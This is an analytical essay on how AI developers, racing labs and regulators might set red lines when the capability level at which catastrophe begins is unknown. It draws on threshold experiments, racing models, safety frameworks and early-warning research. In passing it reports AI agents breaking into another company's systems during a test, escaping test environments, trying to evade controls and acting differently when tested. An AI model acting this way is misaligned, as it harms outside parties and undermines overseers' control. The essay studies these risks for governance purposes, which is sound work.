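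Having more actors tends to speed up exploration when they share the loss and slow it down when each bears its own. AI developers face both situations. A faulty product may bring lawsuits against one company, but a catastrophe would hurt them all. If these incentives dominate, developers will test limits more slowly where a mistake would hurt only themselves than where it would hurt everyone. In an extension of Chen's model, a breakdown also does some damage to the other players, so the two incentives compete.

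### Students at the threshold

Barrett and Dannenberg (2012), in *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, tested in the laboratory whether people can cooperate to avoid a catastrophe. Players paid to cut emissions, and if the group cut too little, it crossed the threshold. Groups cooperated when they knew how much they had to cut, even if they didn't know how bad the catastrophe would be. When they were unsure where the threshold was, cooperation collapsed.

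Barrett and Dannenberg (2014), in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, then varied the amount of uncertainty about the threshold. They put 500 students at the University of Magdeburg into groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend on chips and could buy up to ten at €0.10 each and ten more at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, each member lost €15 from a separate fund of €20. The students announced non-binding pledges and then made their purchases once. After that, a computerised wheel selected the threshold from the range they had been told.

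Suppose a group plans to buy just enough chips to be certain of safety, and the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere in a range w chips wide. A student who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, after allowing for its €0.05 return, but raises the chance of losing €15 by 1/w, an expected loss of €15/w. Buying the chip is worthwhile for the student only if €15/w is at least €0.95, so cooperation should fail when the range is wider than about 15.8 chips. Even in the widest range tested, 100 chips, the group gains about €2 from each €1 chip, but the buyer gets only €0.20 of it.

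| Threshold | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Students who bought at least what they pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

In the second row, the other six groups still had at least a 30 percent chance of avoiding catastrophe. In the last row, only one group had any chance of avoiding it, at 7 percent. Cooperation therefore returned when the range shrank from 20 chips to 10, or from about 7 percent to about 3 percent on either side of the expected threshold.

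Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025), in *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, repeated the test with 40 groups of six who contributed over ten rounds. The average chance of avoiding catastrophe was 90 percent when the threshold was known to be $120, and 42 percent when it could be anywhere from $0 to $240. Some groups learned halfway through that the range had narrowed. Narrowing it to within 30 percent of $120 made no difference. Narrowing it to within 10 percent raised later contributions, and the average chance of avoiding catastrophe rose to 61 percent, though with so few groups the increase in that chance was not statistically significant.

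These percentages depend on the stakes. In Barrett and Dannenberg's game, a loss ten times as large would raise the limit from 15.8 chips to 158, making cooperation an equilibrium even in the widest range. The difficulty of reaching the threshold seems to matter too. In *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, Hurlstone, White and Newell tested 750 people in groups of five. Uncertainty reduced contributions when meeting the average threshold took three quarters of the players' money, but not when it took half.

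The experiments are weak evidence about how governments would behave. The participants were anonymous and had equal funds, and a catastrophe cost each of them €15 in Barrett and Dannenberg's 2014 game and at most $36 in the ten-round game with a $120 threshold. Hurlstone and colleagues point out that students in a single-round game could not respond to what others had done, whereas governments watch one another for decades. Governments can also change the incentives. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, which used trade restrictions to protect the ozone layer.

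The players were also told the odds, which nobody knows for a real threshold. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* reviews studies of this difference, some of which find that groups do worse without known odds, while others find no significant effect. The experiments do show that people respond to these incentives much as the theory predicts, and the theory applies to states and companies to the extent that they face the same incentives.

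### The leader sets the frontier

When ten farmers share an aquifer, how far the water level falls depends on the total amount they pump. AI models' capabilities don't add up this way. If three developers each have a model that scores 160 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the world's highest score is 160, not 480.

Any farmer who stops pumping slows the drawdown a little, but the effect of one AI developer stopping depends on how close it is to the frontier. Suppose three developers are at 60, 55 and 50, and each gains 14 points a year. If the last one stops, the frontier advances as before. If the leader stops, the second reaches 60 about four months later and then continues into untested territory. An agreement to hold the frontier in place therefore has to cover every developer near it, because any one of them could advance it alone, but it does not need to cover those far behind.

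Some dangers from AI do add up across developers. More deployed models give people more opportunities for misuse, and all of them can contribute to harm that accumulates in society. For these dangers, the shared aquifer is the better comparison.

The number of developers also matters if the danger comes from each training run instead of from a fixed threshold. Suppose each point of capability carries a 0.5 percent risk, and three developers each advance through the same 28 points. If they share one fixed threshold, only the first to reach each level takes a risk, and the chance of catastrophe is 13 percent. If each developer's training runs carry a separate risk, the chance is 34 percent.

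### What one developer's safe step tells its rivals

If all actors face the same threshold and crossing it causes disaster immediately, rivals learn as much from a leader's safe step as the leader does. They can all rule out thresholds up to the level the leader has reached, so the rivals can advance to that level without further risk. But the threshold may depend on how well a developer trains and controls its models. A careful developer could then safely pass a level at which a careless one would lose control.

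Suppose the leader has gone safely from 40 to 60, and a rival at 40 wants to follow. Both began with a uniform prior for the threshold, from 0 to 100. The rival thinks there is a 70 percent chance that they share a threshold and a 30 percent chance that each has its own. Before the leader moved, the rival's risk in going to 60 was 33 percent. It is now zero if they share a threshold and still 33 percent if they don't, so the overall risk is 10 percent. The leader's success greatly reduces the rival's risk but doesn't prove that the rival can safely go to 60.

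The rival also sees less than the leader does. If a developer keeps quiet about a model that tried to evade its controls, its rivals will mistake a step that nearly failed for an uneventful one. If disasters come after a delay, neither developer can be sure that the leader's step was safe. The rival may also not know when the leader first reached that level, since companies use new models internally before releasing them.

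### What the prize adds

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) adds competition to the takeoff model described earlier. Three labs each choose a constant share of their computing power for capability research, while 5 percent always goes to safety research. A catastrophe at any lab destroys what all of them have. If they survive, one lab wins a commercial prize worth half the industry's final value. A lab that finishes a year ahead of a rival has 2.5 times that rival's odds of winning. Each lab knows the hazard at every level, so it learns nothing from a rival's safe step.

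Gan asks how much another month of delay must reduce the total hazard for a lab to accept it. If one rule bound all the labs, a reduction of 0.0025 would be enough, because the only loss from waiting would be a month's discounting. A lab deciding alone counts only a third of the hazard that its own speed adds, so it needs a reduction of 0.0075. Fear of losing the prize raises the requirement to about 0.083, which is 33 times the reduction needed under a common rule.

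| Arrangement | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| Two labs racing | 28 months | 53% |
| Three labs racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five labs racing | 15 months | 81% |
| Three labs, prize independent of speed | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule that may add at most 12 months | 30 months | 47% |

The 18-month figure is an input to the model. Gan set the strength of the contest so that three racing labs would spend half their computing power on capability research, as in the AI Futures Project's scenario. The other two motives can't explain such a fast race without the contest, which is a more informative result than the 18 months.

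The prize's contribution to the extra risk is less certain. Removing the contest for the prize first closes 91 percent of the gap in risk between racing and the common rule. Removing the contest after labs have begun to count the full hazard of their own research closes only 39 percent, because the two motives strengthen each other. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, these figures fall to 69 and 20 percent.

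In the model, one lab achieves little by slowing down alone. If one lab slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals cut their research from 50 to 35 percent of their computing power, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 57 percent. Even this may overstate the benefit, because Gan gives each lab its own share of the hazard, and a lab that slows down removes most of its share whatever the others do. If the labs faced a common unknown threshold, one lab's restraint would help only to the extent that it slowed the others.

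In September 2026, six leading AI and chip companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and outside audits but does not limit the speed of development. Gan concludes that the accord would not slow the race. Even if it led every lab to spend 25 percent of its computing power on safety, the chance of catastrophe would fall only to 54 percent, partly because the labs would race harder.

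If every lab published its capability findings immediately, none could get ahead, and in the model they would all slow to the pace of the common rule. In practice, labs publish late and leave things out, and what they publish also reaches foreign competitors. The danger in the model is misalignment, so it also omits misuse of the published work.

Gan also describes a 2026 racing model by Fudenberg and Koh, in which two firms choose how fast to advance towards a safety threshold that rises over time, and a disaster would strike both. The firms can keep racing forever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. This agrees with Diekert's finding that people hold back when they have enough to lose. The model adds that going slowly is harder to sustain when firms can hide their capabilities, because neither can then see whether the other is holding back.

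In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, an industry has a fixed pool of resources, and dividing it among more firms shifts resources towards speed. Gan instead gives each added lab its own computing power. Both models suggest that a more fragmented industry puts more weight on speed. But Gan finds that if each added lab also brings its own hazard, individual labs may slow down as their number grows, although the total risk still rises in the cases tested.

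### The most optimistic actor goes first

The actors discussed so far have held the same beliefs, but real developers disagree about where the threshold is. If any of them can advance the frontier, the most optimistic developer determines how far it goes.

Suppose five developers face the gain of 0.5 and the loss of 20 from the worked example, and each bears the whole loss. They all use uniform priors starting at zero, but with upper limits of 80, 90, 100, 110 and 120. Each stops 40 units below its own limit, so their stopping levels run from 40 to 80. If the middle estimate is right, the best level is 60, but the most optimistic developer continues to 80, and those last 20 units carry a 50 percent risk of disaster. This happens even though no developer is greedy or careless and their estimates are right on average. Philosophers call this problem the unilateralist's curse.

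The problem gets worse with more actors, because the largest of many errors is usually larger than the largest of a few. If each developer's estimate of the upper limit has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 units, two developers will on average take the frontier to about 66, and ten will take it to about 75.

People may also err towards optimism. Dannenberg, Löschel and colleagues (2015), in *On the Provision of Public Goods*, report that in earlier experiments, the less sure people were of a resource's size, the more likely they were to overestimate it and take too much. Wishful thinking is one proposed explanation.

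Reaching 60 without harm then strengthens the optimist's position. It had a 50 percent chance under the most optimistic prior and 25 percent under the most pessimistic, so it doubles the odds in the optimist's favour. This is evidence about levels up to 60, but only weak evidence about the next 20. If the developers share a threshold, the cautious ones can also follow the optimist to 60 at no extra risk, so their caution no longer keeps their own models at a lower level.

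Developers could avoid the problem by pooling their estimates. In the example, averaging the five estimates would stop everyone at 60. A developer who finds that nobody else wants to go further should ask what the others know. But rivals may be holding back only because they lack computing power, in which case their restraint is no evidence of danger. A developer who has fallen behind also has a motive to exaggerate the danger, and the leader has a motive to play it down.

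Outsiders can't easily tell whether a developer goes further because it is optimistic about the threshold or because it has more to gain. A developer that accepts the middle estimate but gains 0.7 from each unit instead of 0.5 will go on to 71. So will a developer that gains the usual 0.5 but puts the upper limit at 111. Better evidence about the threshold might persuade the second developer to stop sooner, but it would do much less to restrain the first, which already accepts the middle estimate.

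## Where should red lines go when the threshold is unknown?

Developers who disagree about where the threshold lies can still agree in advance on a *red line*, a level of capability at which they will act. They can write the red line down and test whether a model has reached it, but nobody can observe the threshold itself until it is too late. A clear red line can therefore still be in the wrong place. For example, a water manager may promise to shut off the pumps once the water table is five metres down, but seawater may enter the aquifer when the table is four metres down, or not until it is forty.

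*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea of red lines to the treaties against chemical weapons, biological weapons and landmines, which treat some risks as intolerable. Sixteen AI developers signed safety commitments at a summit in Seoul in 2024, and companies have since published their own frameworks. These are milder than the treaties, because developers usually promise to add safeguards rather than stop when a model crosses a line.

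### What developers have promised

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, names four capability thresholds: models that could help people with basic training make known chemical or biological weapons, models that could replace the rare experts needed to design new ones, models trusted with enough sensitive work that they could sabotage it, and models that automate research. Earlier versions attached a list of controls to each level. Anthropic now recommends that every developer make a strong argument that the risk is contained, but says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations unilaterally. Its own more modest plans include keeping its present safeguards against weapons misuse, logging all critical development work, and publishing a risk report every three to six months.

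OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) sets lines at two levels, High and Critical. OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risk. A Critical model needs safeguards during development too, whether or not OpenAI plans to release it.

Google DeepMind calls its red lines critical capability levels. Under its *Frontier Safety Framework* of September 2025, it also sets alert thresholds, which are test results indicating that a model may reach a critical level before the next round of tests.

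The EU's code of practice lets developers of the most advanced general-purpose models set their own red lines. Signatories must define tiers of risk, including at least one that their model has not reached, and allow a safety margin. They must also model the risks using "state of the art" methods, which Jackson and colleagues point out the code doesn't define and experts don't agree on. OpenAI explains how it complies with the code in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is separate from the company's own framework and, unlike it, relies on legal thresholds for computing power.

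| | What the lines measure | What crossing requires | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Ability to help make weapons, sabotage sensitive work or automate research | Risk analysis and stronger safeguards, with delay only in some competitive situations | The chief executive and a Responsible Scaling Officer, plus the board and an oversight trust if the case leans on the risks that rivals pose anyway |
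| OpenAI | Skill in biology and chemistry, cyberattack and AI self-improvement | At High, safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too | Company leaders, on the advice of an internal safety group, with a board committee overseeing them |
| Google DeepMind | Similar skills, plus manipulation | A review of the safety case before release | Internal governance bodies |
| EU code | Risk tiers that the developer defines | No release, or a restricted one, if the risk is unacceptable | The developer, under the supervision of the European Commission's AI Office |

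In every row, the company that built the model makes the first judgement about whether it has crossed the line.

### Two crossings in 2026

A model meets OpenAI's Critical level for cyber skills if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target when given only a general goal. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that the company could not rule out this level for GPT-6 Astra, which was still in development. The company paused any internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules.

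By 1 September, OpenAI had firmer evidence. Astra scored 100 percent on a test of writing attacks for known flaws. The model might have seen those flaws in training, so OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws in a browser engine. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. OpenAI then gave the model its first Critical rating. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records that the company released the model two days later. At first, only a small group of testers could use its most advanced cyber skills. OpenAI later gave GPT-6.2 Astra the same rating.

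The line probably made OpenAI more careful, but it is hard to say by how much. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports a two-week pause in part of its training, a longer hold on its largest planned run, and new monitoring that uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the work it covers. But the two-week pause followed a separate incident, in which agents running one of OpenAI's tests broke into another company's systems.

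In November 2026, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for automated AI research because of what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not because of what it had observed from current models. The threshold is met if either its models could replace all its researchers and research engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or the company observes *or expects* AI capability to advance at twice the rate it would without significant help from AI. The doubling must also plausibly come largely from automated research. Anthropic had written in February that ruling out an earlier version of the threshold already required more subjective judgements than it would like.

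This line depends partly on how fast the stock rises, whereas most red lines depend only on its level. In July, Anthropic clarified that it would not count the line as crossed if AI's help only offset a slowdown elsewhere. A company could therefore hand most of its research to AI without crossing the line, as long as overall progress stayed steady.

When a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic has to do fairly little. It must get an outside review of any risk report that covers such models and leaves out important information. It must delay development if it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up, or if its competitors can all show that their risks are contained and Anthropic can't yet match them. These duties apply to models that cross the threshold, so when a crossing is based on expectations about future models, it is unclear which current model they cover.

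### How far below the danger?

The stopping level is the natural starting point for a red line. Suppose the planner thinks disaster is impossible below some level, and the expected loss from the first step beyond it exceeds the gain. The planner should then stop exactly there. But the planner in the models always knows the stock and can halt at will. A developer tests its models only now and then, the tests contain errors, and safeguards take time to install. The red line has to be low enough to allow for all three:

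red line = Q_min − (g · t₁ + e + g · t₂)

Here Q_min is the lowest level at which disaster is credible, g is the growth of capability per year, t₁ is the time between tests, e is the largest measurement error the developer wants to guard against, and t₂ is the time it takes to install safeguards.

The record score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has been rising by 14 points a year, or 3.5 points every three months. Suppose a developer tests its models every three months, the tests can be off by 5 points, and safeguards take three months to install. In the worst case, a model scores just below the red line when its true capability is 5 points higher. Capability rises another 3.5 points before the next test reveals the crossing, and 3.5 more while the developer installs safeguards. The margin therefore has to be 12 points, so if disaster becomes credible at 200, the line belongs at 188.

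At this pace, 12 points of progress takes a little over ten months. If developers will reach, in less time than that, a level where disaster is credible, they have already passed the point where the line should have been.

| Change to the example | Margin in index points |
|---|---|
| None | 12 |
| Tests every six months | 15.5 |
| One new model can add 6 points at once | 14.5 |
| Capability grows by 28 points a year | 19 |
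| The developer stops raising capability until the safeguards are ready | 8.5 |

The row for 28 points shows why a crossing like Anthropic's matters for every other line. If the speed of progress doubles, any line set for the old speed is 7 points too high, even though the danger has not changed. The last row shows that a developer with a credible promise to halt at the line can safely place it 3.5 points higher than one that will carry on while it installs safeguards.

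A developer can also build part of the margin into how it reads its test results. OpenAI acted when it could not rule out the Critical level, so it had in effect already allowed for measurement error. Subtracting another 5 points would count that error twice. A developer that acts on what it expects from its next models has also allowed for some of the growth between tests.

Anthropic's first policy, from 2023, included a margin of this sort. Its tests were supposed to give warning while a model would still need six times as much effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better methods) to become dangerous. In Anthropic's current example of normal progress, effective computing power grows ninefold a year, so a sixfold increase takes just under ten months, close to the illustrative margin here. If progress were twice as fast, it would take less than five months.

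Anthropic dropped the sixfold margin in October 2024, saying that the science of testing was not mature enough to support a precise figure. It also lengthened the interval between full rounds of tests from three months to as much as six, because frequent rounds had left its staff too little time to improve the tests. In the example, the longer interval adds 3.5 points to the margin, so it is worthwhile only if better tests reduce the error by more than that. They might, since Anthropic admitted that some earlier tests had lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. Errors of this kind make models look weaker than they are, and averaging more test results doesn't remove them.

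The less a developer knows about its measurement error, the larger the margin it needs, so being unable to calculate the margin precisely is a poor reason to remove it.

The response time is uncertain too. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first announcing that it could not rule out the Critical level, which is much less than three months. But OpenAI had been strengthening its cyber safeguards with each release since February. Responding to a danger that a developer had not prepared for would probably take far longer.

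Q_min is the hardest figure to obtain. Jackson and colleagues explain that engineers can list the ways a nuclear plant might fail and give each one a probability, but nobody can list all the ways a general-purpose AI system might fail. They compare two proposals for improving on this. One builds detailed scenarios and estimates the risk of each, while the other sets thresholds using a network of linked probabilities that people update as evidence arrives. Neither yet gives a figure that a regulator could adopt. The margin formula therefore accounts for the measurable uncertainties but leaves the largest one to judgement.

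### Older lines around unknown dangers

Resource economists have drawn lines like this since 1952, when Siegfried von Ciriacy-Wantrup proposed the *safe minimum standard*. The rule is to keep a species or other resource above the level at which its loss might become irreversible. Richard Bishop later added an exception for cases where the cost would be unacceptably high. For decades the rule looked like an alternative to weighing costs and benefits.

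In *Safe Minimum Standards in Dynamic Resource Problems* (2008), Michael Margolis and Eric Nævdal showed when the two approaches agree. They divide stock levels into a safe region and a risky one, and identify the conditions under which it is best to go to the edge of the risky region and stay there. Checking these conditions requires fairly little information about risk and damage.

Two cases from the worked example show why so little information may be enough. When the threshold was equally likely to lie anywhere from 70 to 90, the planner stopped at 70 because the first unit past it has an expected loss of 1, twice its gain. With a range of 40 to 120, the first unit past 40 has an expected loss of only 0.25, less than its gain, so a line at 40 is too strict. In both cases, the planner only had to compare the gain and expected loss of the first unit past the low end of the range.

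The case for a line exactly at the edge also depends on the hazard jumping there. Suppose the threshold still lies between 70 and 90, but the probability rises smoothly from zero at 70 to a peak at 80 and then falls again. The first small step past 70 now carries almost no risk, and the planner stops at about 72.4, accepting a 3 percent chance of disaster. With a loss ten times as large, the planner stops at 70.25. For very large losses, the edge is nearly the right place for the line whatever the shape of the prior.

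Earth scientists use a similar method for *planetary boundaries*, which Johan Rockström and colleagues introduced in 2009. They estimate a zone of uncertainty, within which a dangerous change might begin, and place the boundary at its safe end. In the 2015 revision, Will Steffen and colleagues put the zone for carbon dioxide in the air at 350 to 450 parts per million, so the boundary is 350. They explain that the gap between boundary and threshold covers uncertainty about the threshold and gives society time to react to warning signs, which are also the reasons for a margin in AI.

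The concentration of carbon dioxide passed 350 parts per million in the late 1980s and is now above 420. The boundary could still be right even though the world has not obviously tipped, because the zone of uncertainty extends to 450 and some of the effects are slow. But people can't use a line they crossed decades ago to decide when to stop. They can only use it as a target to return to, and returning is slow with carbon dioxide and harder with published AI models.

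### Objections

Any exact line is somewhat arbitrary, since nobody can show that 188 is right and 190 wrong. In the worked example, though, a small error in placing the line makes little difference to expected value. For a planner with a safe record at 50, the best line is at 60. Lines at 55 and 65 each lose 0.125 of expected value, out of 20.5, but the lower one brings a 10 percent risk of disaster and the higher one 30 percent. Someone who is unsure how bad the disaster would be should therefore prefer the lower line. Taking the lowest of many expert estimates would go too far, because the most pessimistic expert would then set the line for everyone, just as the most optimistic developer sets the frontier when there is no line. Pooling the estimates prevents either extreme from setting the limit alone.

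A more damaging complaint is that companies move their lines as they approach them. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recalls that Anthropic originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. When Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, it replaced this commitment with recommendations for the whole industry and public goals of its own. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* objected in 2025 that OpenAI had still not specified what it would do at the Critical level. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was rewriting the framework again just as its models were reaching that level.

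Revising a red line can be reasonable, for example after new information about the danger, the gains or the available safeguards. A run of safe steps is not by itself a reason to raise the line. Anthropic's stated reason for revising its line is competition: if it paused alone, developers with weaker protections would set the pace. This concern matters because one developer's pause does little to stop the frontier from advancing, but competition was already well known in 2023.

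When a developer revises a red line just before a model crosses it, outsiders can't easily tell whether the revision is sound or just convenient. One remedy is to review lines on fixed dates, whether or not any model is near them. *Adaptive Regulation of Emerging Technologies, Risks and Reactions* (2026) recommends periodic review as the default for new technologies, and says regulators should specify the most extreme outcomes before choosing how to deal with them. It would also help if someone other than the developer had to approve any change that raises a line. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes and the board approves them.

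A line may also measure the wrong skill. A benchmark on which a model scores 100 percent, as Astra did, can't show how much further its ability goes. A model may have seen the questions before, or behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki (2026), proposes a more general measure. He argues that developers should compare their models by *perplexity*, which is lower when a model predicts text better, and use the results to inform shared safety standards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one such measure. A commenter from METR quoted there doubts that it is exactly right for pacing, but prefers it to computing power alone because much of the recent acceleration comes from using computing power more efficiently.

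The proposed measure applies to a model after its first stage of training, so it misses skills that later training and tools add. It also doesn't show which danger is getting closer. It would work better as an early trigger that requires a developer to run specific tests for weapons, hacking and automated research. Running more tests makes a false alarm more likely. If ten independent tests each have a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is about 40 percent. For dangers that might be irreversible, a few weeks of unnecessary delay is usually worth accepting.

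Finally, a line may encourage developers to race up to it, since everything below it seems permitted. Speed below the line does no harm if a fixed threshold is the only danger and the line is in the right place. But racing increases g, so developers overshoot further before they notice. The rule should therefore state how far the line drops when progress accelerates.

A shared red line might make cooperation easier because it gives developers an exact number to agree on. In Barrett and Dannenberg's experiments, most groups avoided catastrophe when they knew the threshold exactly, and almost none did when they were very unsure of it. But the students in the experiments knew that falling short by one chip meant catastrophe, whereas developers know that the line includes a margin and that going one point past it is unlikely to be fatal. An agreement therefore needs penalties at the line to deter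 developers as the known threshold deterred the students.

### When a line beats a price or a speed limit

A regulator could instead charge developers for each unit of capability, as a carbon tax charges for each tonne emitted. Martin Weitzman showed in 1974 that when a regulator is unsure what restraint costs, a limit on quantity works better than a price if damage rises steeply with quantity while the benefit of each further unit changes little. Those conditions may well hold for a catastrophe threshold.

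In the worked example, each unit brings a developer 0.5 at every level. A developer that ignores the danger will therefore never stop if the charge is 0.49 and never start if it is 0.51, so no flat charge will make it stop at 60. A charge that rises with the expected loss would, but the regulator would then have to estimate the hazard at every level, not only at the edge. If one developer's gain is 0.7, it will pay the rising charge and go on to 71. That is right if the extra gain benefits society, but wrong if the developer is only winning a prize that a rival would otherwise have won. A red line is therefore safer than a charge in a race, and it is also better when the loss is too large for any developer to pay for.

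Where danger grows gradually, as with many kinds of misuse, a price works better than a red line because it discourages every additional unit of harm, while a line does nothing until a developer reaches it.

The choice between a line and a speed limit depends mainly on whether waiting brings new information or better safeguards. If it brings neither, a line is enough. A speed limit is better if safety work raises the threshold in the meantime, if evidence of earlier mistakes takes time to appear, or if nobody can name a lowest credible level. A regulator can also use both. A speed limit that halves growth to 7 points a year reduces the illustrative margin from 12 points to 8.5, so the line can be set higher.

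OpenAI's leaders have made a proposal that combines them. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, they want safeguards in place before each step up in capability. In effect, this sets a red line at each step, and its effect on the speed of development depends on how long the safeguards take.

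The distance between two lines also has to be at least as large as the margin. Otherwise, a developer can reach the higher line before it has finished responding to the lower one. OpenAI released its first model with a High cyber rating in February 2026, and in August it could no longer rule out Critical. At the usual pace, six months of progress is 7 points on the index, which is less than the illustrative margin of 12.

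## Do precursor incidents show that the threshold is near?

In the basic unknown-threshold model, nothing happens before the disaster, so the planner's only evidence is survival and the only update is truncation. Real planners often also see *precursor incidents*, which are smaller failures or near misses that may carry information about how close the threshold is. For example, a well may turn slightly salty, or an AI agent may get out of its test environment. How informative an incident is depends on how much more likely it is when the threshold is near than when it is far away.

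### What one incident is worth

The planner in the worked example has operated safely at 50 and thinks the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere from 50 to 100. The chance that it is near, meaning within the next 5 units, is therefore 10 percent. Suppose that in any year at this level, the chance of an incident is 60 percent if the threshold is near and 30 percent if it is far.

In 1,000 such situations, the threshold is near in 100, and 60 of those produce an incident. It is far in 900, and 270 of those produce one. After an incident, the chance that the threshold is near is therefore 60 out of 330, or 18 percent. After a quiet year, it is 40 out of 670, or 6 percent. Most incidents are false alarms, but an incident should still nearly double the planner's estimate from the original 10 percent. If an incident raises the estimate, a quiet year must lower it somewhat, because the two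 resulting estimates, weighted by how often each occurs, average to 10 percent.

Survival alone never changed the planner's target of 60, but an incident can. After an incident, the chance that the threshold lies in the next five units is 18 percent, or 3.6 percent per unit. The expected loss per unit is 0.73, more than the gain of 0.5, so the planner stays at 50 for now. After a quiet year, the planner still moves to 60, but at a risk of 16 percent instead of 20. Waiting a year to see whether an incident occurs raises the expected value from 20.5 to about 20.9. In the basic model, waiting would only have delayed the gains.

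These results depend entirely on the two chances assumed at the start.

| Chance of an incident if the threshold is near | Chance if it is far | Belief that it is near after an incident | Belief after a quiet year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 30% | 18% | 6% |
| 30% | 30% | 10% | 10% |
| 6% | 0.6% | 53% | 9.5% |
| 40% | 60% | 7% | 14% |

In the second row, an incident is equally likely whether the threshold is near or far, so the planner learns nothing about the threshold from it, however frightening it is. The event in the third row is rare even when the threshold is near, and rarer still when it is far. One occurrence raises the planner's belief that the threshold is near to above one half, but a year without one lowers it only slightly. The last row could apply if careful developers have more distant thresholds and also find more of their own failures. An incident report would then be weak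 evidence that the threshold is far.

A count of incidents mixes several things together:

reported incidents = number of uses × incidents per use × share detected

Suppose incident reports rise from 10 to 40 in a year. If use has doubled and better monitoring now catches half of all incidents instead of a quarter, the number of incidents per use hasn't changed. The number of reports also doesn't measure severity. Forty agents that each opened a file they shouldn't have may matter less than one agent that needed only one more password to copy a model's weights.

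### Warnings before tipping points

Scientists who study lakes, forests and ocean currents have looked for a warning that doesn't depend on having seen an earlier collapse. Most of them rely on *critical slowing down*. A ball in a hollow rolls back after each knock, but it rolls back more slowly as the hollow gets shallower. If y is the ball's distance from the bottom and α is the rate at which it returns, then

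dy = −α · y · dt + σ · dW

where dW stands for random knocks and σ for their strength. Two measurements taken a time Δ apart have a correlation of e^(−αΔ), and the variance of y is σ²/(2α). If α falls from 1 to 0.1 per month, the correlation between successive monthly measurements rises from 0.37 to 0.90 and the variance grows tenfold. An observer can measure both changes without knowing where the threshold is.

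*From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) sets out what this method requires. The system must drift slowly towards the point where it loses stability, the random knocks must be small and simple, and there must be plenty of good data. To forecast when the system will tip, the drift must also continue in a consistent direction. When these conditions fail, the method can miss a real tipping point or give a false warning. Du Plessis and colleagues add that a warning must have a time limit to be testable, because a forecast of collapse at an unspecified date can never turn out false.

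A common score for such warnings is the probability that a system heading for collapse gives a stronger signal than one that isn't. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect warning scores 1. Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026), in *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, used this score on ten honey bee colonies in northern Italy. Mites infested five, which collapsed, while the other five received treatment and survived. Variance and correlation in the hive temperature often rose before a collapse, as the theory predicts, but they also rose in colonies that survived. With daily data, variance scored 0.32 and correlation 0.48. A fall in average temperature scored highest, at 0.57 with daily data and 0.66 with readings every 20 minutes.

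Ten hives are too few to give reliable scores, but simulations by Proverbio and colleagues suggest that detecting the signals generally requires years of data. The signals became statistically significant only after about 1,600 days, and a one-year record showed no lasting signal. The theory described the mechanism correctly, but a beekeeper couldn't have used it to predict which colonies would die.

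Fast change makes the problem worse. *Early-warning indicators for rate-induced tipping* (Ritchie and Sieber, 2018) found that when a system tips because conditions change too quickly, the usual signals rise late. *Evaluating the skill of a geometric early warning for tipping* (Ritchie, Kachhara and Ashwin, 2026) tested a replacement for these signals on a simple model of the Atlantic overturning circulation, the currents that carry warm water north. In the test, the flow of fresh water into the ocean rises for 100 years, stays at its peak for 300 and falls for 200. The peak would not tip the circulation if the flow changed slowly. But holding it for 400 years causes a collapse, and when it is held for 300, the outcome depends on random variation.

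Ritchie and colleagues compared 100 runs that collapsed with 100 that recovered. The usual slowing-down signal scored about 0.5, no better than a coin flip, until the end, when it dropped lower. The new indicator measures how far the circulation is from a moving boundary between states that will recover and states that will collapse. It was also no better than a coin flip while the flow of fresh water was rising, but it was nearly perfect by the time the flow began to fall, which might still leave time to reduce the flow faster. To calculate it, however, they needed the system's equations and the whole future path of the fresh water. AI developers have neither the equations that govern a loss of control nor a reliable forecast of how capability will grow.

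Warning signals can also come late or not at all. According to *Early Warning Signals Can Vanish or Amplify* (2026), in a system with several interacting parts, the usual signals may appear only very close to the tipping point. *Early warning skill, extrapolation and tipping for accelerating cascades* (2025) describes linked systems in which warning signals precede the first collapse but not the one it triggers.

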